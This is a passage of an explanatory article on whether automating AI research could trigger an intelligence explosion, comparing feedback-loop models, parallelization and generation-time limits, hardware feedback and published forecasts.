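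The feedback loop has little effect on the 57 percent figure. If there were no feedback and software kept improving at its initial, faster pace, three years of progress in one would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Under the assumed range, the probabilities of these speed-ups are 60 and 17 percent, almost the same as the simulation's results. Within a single year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. At the median values, progress hardly accelerates, with each doubling taking 97 percent as long as the last.

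Feedback matters much more for the four-month results. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would fall from 41 percent to 21 percent, and ten years of progress in four months would be impossible.

If labour has a weight of a third instead of a half, the simple calculation of the initial speed-up gives 6 instead of 15, and the median r falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Ho and Whitfill's weights therefore imply a smaller initial speed-up that also fades.

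Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI improves gradually before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, partly because they assumed higher returns and more room for improvement at the earlier starting point. They call their analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

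### More efficient workers and a wider range of tasks

Both calculations treat better software as equivalent to more researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that this can't be right in general. If it were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

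Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Efficiency gains from software progress let the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already perform, while capability gains let AI perform new tasks. Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because each runs into a limit without the other.

Suppose that AI can do half of all research tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed 5.9 times what the human researchers would achieve alone, because they must still do the other half of the tasks. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Capability gains raise this limit but don't add labour, so a fixed number of AI workers is spread more thinly across the tasks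 they can do.

Each condition takes the form of the steady-growth shortcut. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. With both in log points a year, this is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

which is just above the threshold of 1. The labour figure comes from staff numbers at AI companies. The efficiency figure pools four estimates, the main one being the fall in the inference compute needed for a given score on a science exam.

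Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. This is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes 50 percent of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

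Both estimates are very uncertain. The efficiency returns have a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the interval for the capability returns runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate also assumes that the pattern in METR's tasks holds for much longer projects, but the longest of those tasks take a person about 16 hours.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs at random. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The efficiency condition is therefore more likely to fail than the capability condition.

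The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a draw ends in an explosion, and the other five inputs together account for 24 percent. The rest comes from how the rate combines with the other inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. The four estimates of this rate range from 9 percent a year, for the part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale, to more than threefold a year.

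Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is. For example, the draws treat every elasticity between 0 and 0.83 as equally likely. Because the efficiency returns are so near the threshold, a modest change to one range would change the result substantially.

The model also leaves out experimental compute and includes only the compute that runs the AI workers. If a shortage of experiments prevented half of the simulated explosions, the share would fall to about 25 percent. Counting compute as an input also lowers the estimated returns. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80 for labour and compute together, and to 0.26 for labour alone.

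Tadepalli's model may also be too pessimistic. If AI systems become far better than people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as an efficiency gain on one existing task. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which is central to *AI 2027*.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones arrives at a similar list for research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Measuring only one of these could be misleading.

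### How many researchers can work at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if AI systems matched human experts at today's running costs. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate per day by the 500,000 tokens that a model produces on a day-long research task. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that AI companies employ.

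The Jones equation applies the same λ to a jump of this size as to a small increase in staff. At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, a thousand times the research effort makes progress 15 times as fast, and a million times the effort makes it about 220 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this speedup must have a ceiling at any given time. He imagines engineers trying to double a factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

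AI research has similar sequences. Many steps in a training run depend on the previous step's result, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine what they learn. Copies of a model can share code and experiment logs instantly, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. After that, the ceiling rises only as fast as AI researchers find better ways to divide up the work.

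If these methods improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecast is unaffected. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

By Trammell's argument, a historical estimate of r above 1 no longer implies that a software-only loop would lead to an intelligence explosion, though an estimate below 1 still implies that the loop would slow down. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Unlike data on steady growth, the results would distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

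### The time between rounds of research

The Jones equation also assumes that better software adds to the workforce immediately. In practice, AI researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this interval the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds of improvement fit into any finite period. Efficiency then can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large the finite gain in each round.

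Generation times vary widely. AI agents can rewrite the tools and instructions around an existing model in seconds, but a better method for pre-training takes months to show results, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of the system.

A minimum time for each round of research would limit progress early in Chan and colleagues' example. The ninth doubling of efficiency takes 16 days in that example, whereas the largest training runs can now last three months or more. If each round doubled efficiency and took at least a month, progress would stop accelerating after six doublings, about 15 months in, and settle at 4.5 times today's pace. Efficiency would still grow about 4,000-fold a year. With a minimum of three months, progress would reach only 1.5 times today's pace.

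These figures change if later rounds bring larger gains. Growth could then stay faster than exponential even if the interval between rounds stayed fixed, though it would not become infinite in finite time. Ord considers this the default for any loop whose gains keep growing.

Companies could also use some of their efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, the results hardly changed. But they assumed that the length of a training run can halve every time the pace of progress doubles, and Ord doubts that this could continue for long.

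Progress could be dangerous without accelerating indefinitely. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which would leave companies and governments little time to react.

### Why measurements near the threshold say little about timing

Ord's analysis also implies that measuring the feedback today can't settle whether an explosion will happen. If the relation between software and its growth rate doesn't have to follow the Jones equation, returns may rise or fall later, so returns above 1 over some range don't guarantee an explosion and returns below 1 don't rule one out. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence, but would also track how the returns change and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

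Even within the Jones equation, when λ is only slightly larger than β, timing is very sensitive to the difference between them. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 19 months when λ − β is 0.39, 67 months when it is 0.1, and 54 years when it is 0.01. No existing study can measure this difference to within 0.1.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the difference could be arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than some time t for an explosion shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The average waiting time is then infinite, even though an explosion is certain as long as the difference is positive. They also model discoveries as random events, and find that a forecaster who knew all the parameters exactly would have the same percentage uncertainty about the time left, however close the explosion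 was.

### Smarter AI, or just more of it

AI software can become much more efficient without becoming much more intelligent. Ord observes that models like Chan and colleagues' describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, in which each worker may stay as capable as before. He regards these models as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

The true r could be higher or lower than the estimates, depending on how efficiency gains translate into research labour. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, using an efficiency gain to make a model smarter adds more to research than using it to run extra copies, and the true r is higher than the estimates. But extra copies may add less than extra people, which would make r lower. Trammell notes that copies of one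 model tend to share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Efficiency could also improve enormously without producing an AI that is better than people at everything. Much recent progress relies on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord thinks performance on tasks without such a check might level off even with unlimited compute. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, since it could become infinite if AI systems stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

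### Feedback through hardware and the economy

In reality hardware would not stay fixed, because companies could buy more chips and AI systems could design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links, treating AI as one part of an economy-wide loop. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

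A simplified calculation shows why the combined loop is easier to sustain. The amount of AI labour is the product of computing power and software efficiency. If doubling research labour eventually brings r_S doublings of software efficiency and r_H doublings of computing power, growth accelerates when

r_S + r_H > 1

If software contributes 0.32, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, hardware would have to contribute more than 0.68 for the total to exceed 1. The record of transistor density implies an r of about 5 for hardware, but that figure is too high for this purpose because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it measures research input by spending, which includes equipment as well as labour. On the other hand, adding the software and hardware values ignores the extra experiments that more chips would allow.

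The hardware loop is also much slower. A better chip design helps only after a factory has produced the chips, and building a new factory takes years. Even if hardware raises the combined returns well above 1, the early stages of the acceleration could still take years. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have yet to estimate the threshold for a model with economic feedback.

### What current forecasts depend on

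Forecasts of an intelligence explosion differ partly because forecasters define it differently and partly because they disagree about a few of these parameters. The table lists the main forecasts and the input that seems to matter most for each.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Most important input |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Tenfold pace about 17 months after full automation, if r stays high and nothing else limits progress | Labour's weight, λ |
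| Davidson and Houlden | About 60% for three years of progress in one | Initial speed-up |
| Davidson, on compute bottlenecks | 10–40% for a 100,000-fold gain in under a year | Elasticity of substitution |
| Greenblatt | About 50% that a software explosion is feasible | Labour's weight |
| METR's survey | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) for a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Date of automation |
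| Ege Erdil | About 20% for an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Date of automation, elasticity of substitution |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Growth in the range of tasks AI can do |

The last two forecasts are from November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics. In Tadepalli's terms, that advance is evidence of fast capability growth. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI research will go once AI can do it, because checking a proof by computer often takes little compute, while testing a new training method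 may take a lot.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave his forecast in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median date for full automation is 2040, so much of his doubt about an explosion before 2029 may be about whether capable enough AI will exist by then. According to Davidson and Houlden, he and Matthew Barnett were also sceptical in 2025 that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. That view makes most sense if labour and experimental compute are strong complements.

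*AI 2027* is at the fast end of the range. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median. *AI 2027* relies less on r than on how long people would need to reach superhuman AI on their own and how much AIs doing the research would shorten that time. Its forecast depends heavily on the value of research judgement, because it estimates that an AI with the skills of the best human researchers would make software progress 417 times as fast, while one that matched only the best programmers would make it 5 times as fast.

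Some older forecasts were more extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI might go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed in 2013 for an explosion lasting seconds. Neither would be possible if each generation of AI needed a training run of several weeks, so these forecasts depend on how quickly each new generation can be produced.

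*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked AI researchers in 2023 about the argument that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI systems did nearly all research. The median answer was a 41 to 60 percent chance that the argument is broadly correct, the same as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. The question covers technology in general, where factories and laboratory experiments could cause delays that don't affect software.

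The agreement among several recent forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on many of the same sources. Tom Davidson co-wrote both Forethought's simulation and Chan and colleagues' paper, and both take their values of r from Epoch AI's work on counts of papers and authors. Tadepalli uses different data on efficiency but takes the growth of research labour mostly from the same OpenAI staff figures as Ho and Whitfill. An error in these shared sources would affect most of the forecasts.
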